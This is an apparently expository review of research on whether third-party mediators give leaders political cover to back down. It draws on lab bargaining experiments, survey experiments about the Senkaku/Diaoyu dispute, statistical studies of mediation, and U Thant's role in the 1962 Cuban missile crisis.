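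In the second study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own people when it supposedly came from Israel's dovish government. A leader whose own hawks are suspicious may therefore want the terms attributed to a mediator rather than to either the leader or the enemy.

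None of these studies used a mediator. Maoz (1999) came closer in *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, presenting Israeli Jews with the same appeal for Israeli concessions from either an American or a Palestinian source. Participants responded more favourably to the American appeal, and the size of the difference depended on whether they were hawks or doves. Because the United States is Israel's patron, the result supports using a friendly third party but does not show that a neutral one would do as well.

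### A mediator with no face to save

Mediators might also help for reasons unrelated to saving face, for example because people tell them things they would not tell an opponent. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested that possibility in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, where participants had little reason to feel embarrassed. They matched students anonymously, changed the pairs every round and, in one version of the game, used a computer as the mediator.

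Two players had to divide 100 points. Each was either strong or weak and knew only their own type. If they failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70. A strong player took all of it from a weak one, while two players of the same type got 35 each. Before bargaining, they could send a message about their strength, which did not have to be true, either to each other or confidentially to the computer. When strong and weak players were equally common, the computer followed these rules, which everyone could see:

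| Messages received | Computer's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise refuses to mediate |

The refusals discourage weak players from claiming to be strong. The 50–50 proposals hide the opponent's type, so a strong player cannot be sure of facing someone weak. In theory, everyone tells the truth, accepts whatever the computer proposes, and avoids conflict 87.5 per cent of the time. Fey and Ramsay proved that a mediator without information of its own cannot help when players are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting. Their proof does not apply here, because the players in this experiment are uncertain about each other's strength.

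Confidentiality made people more honest. Weak players admitted their weakness 31 per cent of the time to an opponent and 57 per cent of the time to the computer. In sessions where only a third of players were strong, the figures were 30 and 64 per cent. But in both sets of sessions, peace was no more common with the computer than with direct messages.

One reason is that the theoretical solution makes accepting a 50–50 proposal worth no more to a strong player than fighting. If everyone is honest, a strong player who receives this proposal has a four-in-seven chance of facing another strong player and a three-in-seven chance of facing a weak one. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. If only 57 per cent of weak players are honest and the rest claim to be strong, the chance of facing a weak player rises to about 46 per cent, and fighting becomes worth about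 51. Honest strong players in fact rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received. Each lost little, but their rejections led to considerably more conflict.

Casella and colleagues also tried student mediators, who chose their own proposals. Peace was about 8 percentage points less common with them than with direct messages, after adjustment for differences between sessions. These results weaken one rival explanation for mediators' success, that confidential messages alone bring agreement. They don't support the idea that mediators provide cover for concessions, because an anonymous player who admits weakness to a computer has no reputation to protect.

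Trust in the mediator may matter more than the procedure. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, in *When Does Mediation Work?*, had people bargain after a task in which they could not tell whether effort or luck explained who had done better. Mediators' recommendations did not raise the overall rate of agreement. In preliminary results, people who trusted the mediator agreed more often and more quickly than those who bargained without one. But the experimenters did not assign trust, and people who trust mediators may also be easier to reach agreement with.

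### From students to governments

Experimenters can decide who gets a mediator, which removes the selection problem in studies of real disputes. They can also keep the terms identical and change only who delivers them, a comparison that no historical crisis allows.

The size of the effects is much harder to apply to disputes between states. Casella and colleagues' students earned between $16 and $37, amounts small enough that a little pride can outweigh the money. A government facing bombardment has far more reason to concede despite its pride, but its leader may also lose office for doing so. Higher stakes strengthen both the reasons to concede and the reasons to refuse, and the laboratory cannot show which would grow faster.

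Most of the students also bargained for themselves and left when the session ended. They had no generals to persuade, and no opponent could return a year later with a larger demand. Even the bargainers on camera knew only that strangers might watch them in a classroom. These experiments measured how bargainers felt and behaved, how an opponent interpreted a concession, and how people judged a proposal, but not whether the people a negotiator represents would forgive a concession because a mediator had requested it.

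## Survey experiments on how the public judges a mediated concession

Researchers can ask people directly whether they forgive a leader for conceding through a mediator. In a survey experiment, researchers write a short account of a crisis, divide respondents into groups at random and change one detail for each group. One group might read that the leader backed down and gave no reason, and another that the leader backed down and accepted mediation. Everyone then rates the leader. Because the groups are random, any large difference between their ratings should come from the detail that changed.

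The group that gets no explanation is the baseline. If 40 per cent of that group approve of the leader, and 50 per cent of the group that reads about a mediator approve, the mediator raises approval by 10 percentage points. Half of the second group still do not approve, so a mediator can help without making the concession popular.

### Five ways for China to back down

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, used an experiment they ran in China in 2015. Respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan over a group of islands in the East China Sea, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyu. Quek and Johnston compared five ways in which a Chinese leader might back down:

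- pledging to use economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's "peaceful identity"
- citing the damage a conflict would do to China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- giving way to military threats from the United States

Approval rose above the baseline in every case except when the leader gave way to American threats. In that case it fell below the baseline, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American military pressure may make it harder for them to back down.

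This supports the idea that it matters whom a leader appears to yield to. But the American and UN versions differ in more than the actor, because the United States threatened while the UN mediated. Respondents may have objected to the United States, to the threat or to both. A cleaner experiment would have the UN and the United States make the same request in the same words.

The other three successful justifications needed no mediator. One was an appeal to peaceful identity, which draws on many Chinese people's belief that their nation is uniquely peace-loving. Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high. Here's how Beijing reins it in* describes this as a sentiment the government can mobilise to calm a crisis. A Chinese leader can make this appeal without an outsider's help or the coercer's cooperation.

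The UN also started with an advantage in China. In a poll that Dooley (2014) reported in *Chinese public has no appetite for Senkakus fight*, a majority of Chinese citizens thought the UN was the right place to settle their country's maritime disputes with Japan. China has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, so its citizens have little reason to see the UN as a tool of a foreign power. A less familiar mediator might help their leader less.

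The experiment is more than a decade old, but newer polling suggests that the underlying attitude has lasted. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, surveyed 2,506 people in China between October 2025 and January 2026. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026), the public was "ready to deal but not back down" in the trade conflict with the United States and wanted Beijing to be treated as an equal. Political cover is meant for people with those views, but the poll did not test whether a mediator would satisfy them.

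### What UN mediation was worth in Japan

Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) studied the Japanese side of the same dispute in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*. About 45 per cent of their respondents supported a leader who backed down without a justification, compared with about 60 per cent when the UN mediated. Nguyen Cao (2025) reports these figures in *To war or not to war*, which tested a much more painful retreat.

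In Nguyen Cao's scenario, China occupies one of the disputed islands. The Japanese government first takes a tough stance and then backs down, in effect accepting the loss. In December 2021, 1,905 Japanese voters read this account online. One group's version included no reason for the retreat, and each of the other five groups read a different reason. All the voters rated the government on a five-point scale from −2 (strong disapproval) to 2 (strong approval).

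| Government's reason for backing down | Change in approval, in percentage points | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | (21% approve) | −0.52 |
| China threatens economic sanctions | +1 | −0.45 |
| Mediation by the United Nations | +14 | −0.14 |
| China threatens war | +15 | −0.17 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | +17 | −0.07 |
| Japan will take China to an international court | +21 | 0.08 |

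UN mediation raised approval by roughly 15 points in both this survey and the one by Kohama, Quek and Tago. Approval rose from about 45 to 60 per cent in their milder crisis, and from 21 to 35 per cent in this one, where the country lost an island. The two surveys used different samples and scenarios, so the similar gains may be a coincidence. If they are not, mediation adds a fairly fixed amount of support, which is enough to win a leader majority approval for a small retreat but not for a large one.

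Nguyen Cao describes the court and the UN as the most effective justifications. The figures support this for the court but not for the UN, which did slightly worse than the warning about casualties. If the six groups were of equal size, each had about 318 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points between two of them. The UN, the threat of war and the expected casualties were therefore about equally effective, and a prime minister can cite casualties without any mediator.

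Accepting or seeking UN mediation raised the leader's approval in all three experiments, but a warning about economic damage helped the leader in China and did almost nothing in Japan after the island was lost. Nguyen Cao suggests that Japanese people may have felt able to withstand Chinese sanctions because their country had coped with China's restrictions on rare earth exports, or may have cared less about the economy once territory was gone.

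A draft study from Taiwan is less encouraging because it found a backlash against backing down, whatever the justification. Taiwan is not a UN member, so its leaders would in any case find it hard to justify a concession by pointing to a UN mediator.

### A mediator beside a court

Nguyen Cao's experiment appears to be the only one that compares a mediator with a court. At first sight, it supports Allee and Huth's argument that legal rulings give leaders better cover. The average rating was seven points higher with the court than with the UN, although chance could explain a gap that small, and the court was the only reason for conceding that brought the average above zero.

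But the respondents read that Japan would sue China, not that its leader had obeyed a ruling. Nguyen Cao classes suing as limited retaliation and notes that the Japanese public strongly believes in its country's legal case. Approval might be very different if the judges awarded the island to China. The experiment shows that going to court is popular, but it doesn't test what happens when a government loses there, which Allee and Huth's argument depends on.

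The evidence on mediators has a similar gap. A leader who calls for UN mediation has not yet accepted anything the mediator proposes, and some respondents may have hoped that the UN would get the island back. Khrushchev, by contrast, had agreed to what Thant asked. An experiment to test that kind of cover would have the leader make the same concession in every version and change only who had asked for it.

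No published experiment seems to vary the mediator, either. All three experiments used the UN, so they cannot show whether Switzerland, Oman or a patron would do better or worse. The nearest substitute is Maoz's comparison of American and Palestinian appeals for Israeli concessions.

### How the retreat looks from abroad

A leader who backs down also has a reputation abroad to protect. Kohama, Quek and Tago measured damage to that reputation as well as political damage at home. The strategies that reduced the political damage at home also made the domestic public think the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not change the damage to its reputation among outsiders.

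This result conflicts with Podell and Knapp's wage talks, in which a mediator made a concession look less weak to the opponent. The newer result deserves more weight for disputes between states because it concerns a real rivalry in which people already hold views about the other side. It also fits the theory that a mediator protects a leader's reputation least with the coercer.

Foreign audiences seem to understand the leader's difficulty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada 2026) reports a survey of 1,404 Americans, who correctly expected a rival leader to lose support at home for backing down from a threat. They expected this equally of democratic leaders and dictators. A coercer's public might therefore accept that the other leader needs a way to concede without losing face, though a government that explained this openly would defeat that purpose.

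### What the coercer can do without a mediator

Leaders often "tie their hands" in a crisis by taking a public stand that the public would punish them for abandoning. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, identified three ways the opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down. The opponent can issue a counterthreat, which lets the leader cite the danger as a reason to back down, offer reassurance, or frame backing down as the right thing to do. In Quek's experiments, these strategies reduced both public disapproval of backing down and the perceived damage to reputation.

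The success of counterthreats is surprising given the Chinese reaction to American threats in 2015. In Nguyen Cao's experiment, a Chinese threat of war also made Japanese respondents more forgiving, as Nguyen Cao had expected because of Japan's strong anti-war sentiment. Chinese respondents may have found yielding to the United States especially humiliating because it was an outsider to the islands dispute. A threat can evidently either excuse a concession or insult the public, and a coercer that misjudges which it will do makes the concession harder to get. Reassurance looks safer, and a mediator can deliver that too.

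The coercer can also do harm by celebrating. During the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and Koo (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, tested ways for the Chinese government to present a retreat to its own public as a win. Some of these win frames worked, but when the American government used the same frames, it could undermine Beijing's effort, even if the Americans were the ones backing down. These results support the argument that a coercer has to let the mediator take the credit and then stay quiet.

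### From approval ratings to political survival

In most of these experiments, respondents read the government's explanation but no rebuttal from its critics. A real opposition would say that the mediator was speaking for the enemy. Suppose critics persuaded half of Nguyen Cao's UN group of this, and approval among those people fell to 21 per cent, the level in the group that got no explanation. The gain from mediation would shrink from 14 points to 7. Approval might fall even further among people who felt deceived. But governments can also answer their critics and combine several justifications, whereas each of Nguyen Cao's respondents read at most one.

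Nationalists are the people most likely to make such accusations, and they are difficult to persuade. In *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Chan (2024) tested methods the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could see that the government was trying to persuade them. This last result fits poorly with the view that cover fails once people notice it. At least in China, some patriots may take an obvious official effort as a signal to support the government's position.

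The same habit could distort the surveys. The China Leadership Monitor points out that people who answer online surveys in China never learn who the researchers are or whether the government can see their replies. If caution raised approval equally in every group, it would not change the differences between groups. But respondents who want to give a safe answer may find that easier when the survey supplies an official reason for the retreat. This might explain part of the Chinese result, though probably not all of it, since Japanese respondents had less to fear and also responded to most of the reasons they read.

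Even if respondents answer honestly, these surveys measure only public opinion, and a leader may have more to fear from colleagues. Davies, Edney and Wang (2022), in *Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands*, describe two ways in which nationalism could push China towards conflict. Citizens might come to see the leadership as traitors, or rivals within the system might use nationalist feeling against it, as when a military that wants a larger budget stirs up hostility abroad. UN mediation could help with the first danger. It would do less to restrain a general who knows how the deal came about and gains from opposing it, though it could make public anger harder to rouse.

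A dispute since the experiments shows that a concession can put more than a leader's approval at risk. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, suggested that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait might count as a threat to Japan's survival. China restricted trade and travel in response, and according to *Managing Difference* (2026) its campaign was still going on more than eight months later. Japan did not retract the remark. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo's resolve* argues that a retreat would have damaged Japan's alliances and international reputation as well as Takaichi's standing at home. If Kohama, Quek and Tago are right, a mediator could have reduced the harm to Takaichi's standing but done little to protect Japan's alliances and reputation.

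## Statistical studies of international disputes

Statistical studies look at what real governments did, rather than at how survey respondents judge invented leaders. Researchers record the features of many past crises or territorial claims and check which features go together. The records seldom show what a leader privately wanted or what the public would have forgiven, so researchers look for indirect signs of political cover. If cover matters, leaders who expect trouble at home for conceding should turn to mediators more often than other leaders, and they should concede more when they have one.

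### Which leaders end up with a mediator

Beardsley (2010) examined which international crises since the First World War received mediation. Mediation was more likely when leaders faced higher potential audience costs for seeking peace and when the sides were more inclined to make concessions. This pattern would follow if leaders use mediators as political cover for concessions, because leaders do not need cover if they do not intend to concede or if their public would welcome a concession.

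Destructive fighting also made mediation more likely, but states in the most destructive conflicts seemed to need political cover less. This fits the invented example of a leader's arithmetic, in which a leader under enough pressure conceded with or without a mediator. Another possible explanation is that a public that has lost thousands of soldiers may want peace so badly that conceding is no longer unpopular. Either way, cover should help most in disputes that have not yet become very destructive, such as a standoff at sea or a round of sanctions.

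Beardsley also found that mediation was less likely where neighbouring states had more potential to intervene, though he had thought that outside states with a stake in the result might lobby to mediate. Such neighbours may prefer to join the fight, or the parties may not trust them.

These results concern whether a mediator was involved, not whether the mediator made conceding easier. When both leaders fear their publics, they will struggle to settle directly, so a mediator may step in simply because direct talks have failed. That would produce the same correlation even if the mediator only carried messages.

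### Why settlement rates mislead

Comparing how often disputes end in a settlement with and without a mediator would not answer the question, because mediators do not take cases at random. Suppose that, without a mediator, 80 of 100 easy disputes and 20 of 100 hard ones end in a settlement, and that a mediator raises the chance of settlement by 10 percentage points for both kinds.

| Disputes that get a mediator | Settled with a mediator | Settled without one | Apparent effect |
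|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hard, 20 easy | 42 of 100 | 68 of 100 | −26 points |
| 20 hard, 80 easy | 78 of 100 | 32 of 100 | +46 points |

The mediators are equally good in both rows, but selection bias makes them look harmful in one and extremely effective in the other. Real disputes show signs of both patterns. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, a review of research on outside intervention in armed conflicts, cites evidence that the parties to civil wars accept mediation only when the fighting is most intense. But potential mediators are especially drawn to conflicts where a peace agreement looks achievable, partly because success brings prestige. In a 2006 dissertation, Beardsley found that crises tend to get a mediator when the obstacles to a bargain are small enough for mediation to have a good chance, or when the parties want a mediator for devious reasons, such as playing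 for time.

A selection model is one way to correct for this. It estimates two equations together, one for which crises get a mediator and one for how crises end. Some crises get a mediator even though their recorded features made one unlikely. If these crises also end unusually well, the model lowers the estimated effect of mediation, on the assumption that they shared some unrecorded advantage, such as a private readiness to settle. When Beardsley took selection into account, factors that had seemed irrelevant to the outcome turned out to matter, including the type of mediator and the balance of power. The correction is reliable only if the model's assumptions about unrecorded factors are sound.

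Rohner is more sceptical and concludes that researchers have found it difficult to establish that mediation causes peace. In other fields they can use accidents of weather or geography that change one factor without affecting the others, but almost everything they measure in studies of mediation is a politician's choice. Rohner writes mainly about civil wars, but governments choose their mediators in disputes between states too.

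### Which side gives way

In *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions* (2014), Beardsley and Lo studied political cover more closely by separating concessions according to which side made them. They used the Issue Correlates of War data, which record states' competing claims to territory, maritime zones and rivers. In each dispute, the challenger wants to change the status quo and the defender wants to keep it.

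A challenger that drops its claim to an island it does not hold is no weaker than before. Its leader's main difficulty is explaining the concession at home, so Beardsley and Lo expected challengers to need political cover most. A defender that hands over an island loses territory, so its main obstacle should be the commitment problem.

| | Concessions by challengers | Concessions by defenders |
|---|---|---|
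| Legal dispute resolution | Strong increase, even in major one-sided concessions | Strong increase, even in major one-sided concessions |
| Mediation | Increase in minor concessions only | No increase |

Mediation did most to enable one-sided concessions by challengers when the issue mattered a great deal to the states involved, which is when leaders most need political cover for conceding. Legal rulings did most to enable one-sided concessions when earlier attempts to manage the dispute had failed and left the sides mistrustful.

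The difference between challengers and defenders makes one form of selection bias less likely. If mediators were simply more often present when both sides were ready to settle, defenders should also have conceded more in their presence. Selection may still exaggerate the advantage of courts, because a government that agrees in advance to obey a ruling has probably decided that it could accept losing, whereas a government can accept a mediator without intending to concede anything.

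The result for defenders is discouraging for a government under pressure to concede. A government facing a demand to dismantle weapons or withdraw from a province is in the defender's position, because it already holds what its rival wants it to give up. A government asked to refrain from a further step, such as sending more ships, is closer to a challenger, and a mediator may have a better chance with it. The result does not prove that political cover is useless to defenders. A mediator could make a withdrawal easier to explain at home, but the defender might still refuse because it fears the next demand.

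### Leaders who choose a court

Allee and Huth studied nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory to find out when leaders choose legal dispute resolution over direct negotiation. Leaders were more likely to choose it when they were highly accountable to political opponents at home and when the dispute mattered greatly to the public at home. For example, a prime minister with a narrow majority who might lose a cherished province has more reason to let judges decide than a dictator bargaining over empty desert, who can simply sign a treaty.

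Governments may also go to court for reasons unrelated to political cover. In a companion article, Allee and Huth (2006) compare the cover explanation with a realist one, based on power and strategic interests, and a legal one, in which the law gives the two sides an obvious point to settle on. Neither alternative clearly explains why leaders with strong domestic opponents would go to court more often than others, so the result on accountability is good evidence for the cover explanation. It is not conclusive, because many accountable governments are democracies, and citizens who are used to fair courts at home may be more willing to trust an international court.

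Allee and Huth set out to explain the choice of a court, so selection does not distort their study in the usual way. But the study shows what leaders expected from a court, not whether voters forgave leaders who lost. It also compares courts with direct talks, so it cannot show how a leader would choose between a court and a mediator. Beardsley and Lo's comparison is more useful for that, and it favours courts.

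### Who agrees to mediate

A target that wants a mediator also has to find one. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues studied which third parties mediated territorial, maritime and river disputes in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. Democracies mediated more often and more successfully. Powerful states also mediated more often, as did states close to the disputants or with economic and political ties to them.

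Kydd argues that a neutral mediator who wants only peace will exaggerate the danger of war. An extension of this argument adds a penalty for lying, equal to the chance that someone exposes the lie multiplied by the size of the lie. Once the chance of exposure is high enough, even a neutral mediator does better by telling the truth. A free press raises that chance, so democratic mediators should be easier to believe.

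In 1852, the US Senate demanded details of the mission of R. M. Walsh, an envoy sent to mediate between Santo Domingo and Haiti. President Millard Fillmore handed over the correspondence, and the *New York Times* printed it in full, including instructions on when Walsh should threaten Haiti with a French and British blockade. Crescenzi and colleagues cite the episode to show how openness keeps a mediator honest. It also shows why an open government may be a poor choice for a state that needs to appear to concede to the mediator rather than to its opponent, since the public can read the mediator's instructions and see whose demand the mediator is making.

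Democracies also have more to lose if mediation fails, since their voters can remove a leader who damages the country's reputation. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) reports that democracies tend to avoid the bloodiest civil wars for this reason. The analysis pairs each year of each civil war since 1946 with every other country that could have mediated, for a total of almost 295,000 combinations. Mediation took place in only 0.14 per cent of them.

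The estimates imply that in a war with 25 battle deaths the year before, a democracy's odds of mediating were about 2.3 times those of an otherwise similar non-democracy. At 1,000 deaths, the two were about equally likely to mediate. Another test, on disputes between states, showed the same pattern. Democracies are therefore most willing to mediate before the killing becomes severe, which is when Beardsley's results suggest that cover is most useful.

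Mediation can hurt the mediator even when it succeeds. President Jimmy Carter felt that his Middle East peace work had hurt him politically, partly because opponents objected to how hard he had pushed Israel. Norway's government worried about its reputation as a patient mediator after full-scale war returned to Sri Lanka in 2006.

Researchers disagree about whether the best mediators are the ones who come forward. Crescenzi and colleagues study both when mediation happens and whether it succeeds, and conclude that disputants and mediators have some foresight and use mediation when it is most likely to work. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on, and that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Beber writes about violent conflicts, while Crescenzi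 and colleagues include claims to rivers and fishing grounds, many of which never lead to violence. If Beber is right, well-chosen mediators could achieve more in wars than the historical record suggests.

The mediator's own politics might offer a way around the selection problem. Todhunter (2017) argues that when US presidents mediate depends more on domestic risks and rewards than on the national interest or the state of the conflict. If so, one of two similar disputes could get an American mediator only because it broke out when the president was doing well in Congress. Comparing such disputes would come closer to an experiment, though an imperfect one, since a president who controls Congress can also promise more aid.

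### Whether the concession lasts

A leader who concedes to a mediator also needs the settlement to hold. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) compares the short-term and long-term effects of mediation in crises from 1918 to 2001. It finds that a mediator helps the sides find terms both can accept in the short run, but that the agreement is less durable in the long run than one they would have reached by themselves. Beardsley attributes this to the artificial incentives to sign that the mediator creates. For example, a government that signs because a great power has offered it aid has less reason to keep the agreement once the great power loses interest.

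In *The mediation dilemma*, Beardsley argues that relying on mediators raises the risk of another war later, while refusing them may prolong the present one. The book develops this argument with two data sets and cases from Theodore Roosevelt's mediation between Russia and Japan in 1905 to the 2005 agreement in the Indonesian province of Aceh.

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that manipulators, who use aid and threats, did more than communicators or formulators both to bring about a formal agreement and to help end the crisis. This suggests that much of mediators' success comes from their resources rather than from giving leaders cover to concede. But the two are hard to separate, because a mediator who can threaten a government also gives its leader a better excuse for conceding.

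In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, the political scientists Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg disputed both the theory and the evidence behind the claim that such heavy-handed mediation leads to instability. They disagreed with Beardsley partly about how to measure durability. His original analysis looked at changes in the hazard rate, the risk that a peace that has survived so far will now collapse. Ruhe and Volg looked at survival, the share of settlements still in force after a given time.

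Whether mediated settlements appear more durable than others can depend on the measure used. Suppose mediated settlements have a 2 per cent risk of collapse in each of their first five years and a 10 per cent risk in each year after that, while other settlements have a steady annual risk of 6 per cent. Mediated settlements have the higher hazard rate from the sixth year. But 90 per cent of them survive the first five years, compared with 73 per cent of the others, and their survival rate remains higher until about the tenth year. A government that wanted peace for the next few years would therefore choose mediation, despite the higher risk of collapse later.

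In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepted that survival gives a clearer picture of the choice facing policymakers, but maintained that almost all of the original findings still stood. Beardsley also accepted that mediation without aid or threats does less for the stability of peace than the first analysis had suggested. This matters for political cover because a mediator who contributes only a respectable name to a concession is mediating without aid or threats.

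Selection effects also complicate these results, since some mediated settlements may collapse because the disputes were unusually hard from the start. Political cover could also make a settlement more fragile. A leader who tells the public that a concession was only a courtesy to the mediator has not persuaded them that the loss was worth accepting, and a successor can more easily promise to reverse it.

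## Case history: U Thant in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Data sets on disputes can show that a state conceded while a mediator was present, but they seldom show why. For the Cuban missile crisis, historians have the leaders' letters, notes of American telephone calls and minutes of Soviet leadership meetings, so they can follow a mediator's attempt to provide political cover almost hour by hour.

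U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had been Acting Secretary-General of the United Nations for less than a year when the crisis began. He had taken over after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in 1961. The Soviet government had quarrelled with Hammarskjöld and wanted to replace his post with three secretaries-general, representing the West, the communist states and the non-aligned countries. *Modifying "a very dangerous message"* (Catterall, 2014) reports that British officials saw Thant as the only candidate who could defeat that plan. Thant needed Soviet consent to keep the job, so he had a personal reason not to look like an American agent.

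### An appeal that suited neither government

Kennedy announced the naval blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade was legally an act of war. On the evening of 23 October, some 40 non-aligned governments met to look for a way to end the crisis, and they pressed Thant to act. The next day, the quarantine took effect and Thant sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical messages. He asked for a pause of two or three weeks, in which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States would suspend the quarantine.

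American officials disliked the idea because they would give up their main means of pressure while Soviet crews finished the missile sites. Dorn and Pauk report that Stevenson asked Thant to wait 24 hours. Thant refused, but agreed to call for a halt to construction when he spoke to the Security Council that night. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy that Thant's message was "very dangerous". The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin, was also unhappy and scolded Thant for not condemning the blockade.

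Khrushchev answered Kennedy and Thant differently. In a letter that reached Kennedy on the evening of 24 October, Khrushchev refused to instruct Soviet captains to obey the American navy. He wrote that Kennedy would reject such conditions if anyone dictated them to the United States, and added, "And we also say--no." The next afternoon Thant received a cable from Khrushchev that read, "I agree to your proposal, which is in the interest of peace."

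The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two requests differed. Kennedy wanted Soviet ships to submit to a blockade that would continue. Thant wanted the blockade suspended too, and he did not ask in his message for the missiles to be removed. Khrushchev had good reason to prefer Thant's terms, whoever proposed them.

Kennedy never accepted the first appeal. The State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 25* (1962) records that he struck out a phrase about giving the parties time, in case it suggested that he would agree to a pause. In his reply, *Message to the Acting Secretary General of the United Nations* (1962), he said that the answer lay in removing the weapons and offered only to have Stevenson discuss arrangements. Soviet diplomats soon exploited his refusal. According to their report on talks with Thant on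 26 October, which is in the Wilson Center's digital archive, they told him that the Soviet Union had agreed to his proposal and the United States had not.

### A request drafted in Washington

At about 10:30 on the night of 24 October, Ball told Kennedy that they had no option but to test the quarantine in the morning. A Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, was approaching the line. Kennedy called back 45 minutes later and suggested that Thant make another appeal. He did not yet know that Khrushchev would accept the first one.

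Stevenson telephoned Thant and got him out of bed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Stevenson and Ball, October 25*, Stevenson told Thant he had alarming news about a possible clash at sea and suggested that Thant follow up with a proposal of his own. He did not reveal that Washington was preparing a text. Thant said he did not understand it all but would do it. Stevenson had also told Thant that the American reaction to his first appeal looked favourable on certain conditions. Ball objected that it did not look favourable to the proposal as it stood.

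Thant therefore agreed to help before he knew whose words he would be sending. He must have had little doubt about that the next morning, when Stevenson gave him the typed page.

That afternoon Thant sent both leaders his appeal to keep their ships apart. Stevenson (1962) passed the message on to Kennedy in *Telegram 1458 from USUN to Rusk*. Thant offered in the message to tell Khrushchev that he had "assurances from your side" once he knew what Kennedy had done. Kennedy promised to comply if the Soviet government "accepts and abides by your request". Khrushchev's agreement arrived on the morning of 26 October, with a warning that the halt must be "purely temporary".

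This exchange is a better test of political cover than the first, because American officials wrote Thant's request and the quarantine stayed in force. Within two days Khrushchev went from refusing to let his captains obey the blockade to keeping them outside it. But Thant's request was easier to accept than Kennedy's demand, because ships waiting outside the line did not have to let American sailors aboard.

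Soviet diplomats cared whether a request came from Thant or from the United States. On 26 October Thant tried to give them an American letter describing the blockade area, but they refused to take it, according to the Wilson Center's translation of their report. They had agreed to stay out of the area as a favour to Thant, and accepting an American description of it might have looked like obeying an American order. The next day, as the *Grozny*, a ship under Soviet charter, neared the blockade line, Kennedy asked Thant to tell the Soviet side where the line was.

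### The ships that had already turned

Khrushchev had begun to retreat before Thant wrote to him. In *One Minute To Midnight*, Dobbs (2008) used Soviet and American records to plot the ships' positions. At about 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, Moscow ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to turn back, a few hours after Kennedy's speech and well over a day before Thant's first appeal. Khrushchev let five ships that were already close to Cuba continue, including the *Aleksandrovsk*, which carried nuclear warheads, along with tankers and ships with non-military cargo.

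On the morning of 24 October, the two Soviet ships that the White House expected the navy to intercept were more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line, heading home. Yet Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that day that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had blinked.

Stevenson told a Senate committee in March 1963 that Thant's intervention had "led to the diversion of the Soviet ships", but the dates rule this out for the ships carrying missiles. On 25 October Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported that apparently only tankers were still on course. The navy had let one of them, the *Bucharest*, through after its crew said it was carrying petroleum. In the same note, reprinted in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, Hilsman observed that Moscow was in effect already complying with Thant's proposal.

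A mediator can still help a leader justify a retreat that has already begun. Khrushchev secretly ordered ships to turn back, and by the time he had to explain the order, he could cite an appeal from the United Nations. Holding back the remaining ships also removed a real danger. Four Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes were near the quarantine line, and the US Navy was dropping practice depth charges to make submarines surface. The State Department had told Moscow what these signals meant, but nobody told the submarine crews.

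### Khrushchev gives up the missiles

On 25 October Khrushchev also raised the larger concession with the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The minutes, published as the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), contain the line "Dismantle the missile installations". In return he wanted Kennedy to promise not to invade Cuba. He put a version of this offer to Kennedy on 26 October, and on the 27th he also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey.

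On 27 October Khrushchev still wanted the United Nations involved. His message that day welcomed Thant as a mediator and, in the text later compiled by the State Department, offered to "declare this pledge in the United Nations". Macmillan had similarly offered to immobilise Britain's Thor missiles under UN supervision to help "save the Russians' face".

Khrushchev made the final concession directly to Kennedy. Radio Moscow broadcast his acceptance on 28 October. In his letter, quoted in the Washington Monthly's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, Revisited*, he told Kennedy that he would "dismantle the arms, which you describe as offensive", and ship them home. He told the Presidium that "to save the world, we must retreat". By then American forces were one step short of war readiness, a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and Castro was warning that an invasion was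 almost inevitable.

Khrushchev made the smaller concession to U Thant and the larger one to Kennedy. This fits the argument that a leader under enough pressure will yield even without a mediator to help him save face. He could also point to Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, which made the retreat look like a trade.

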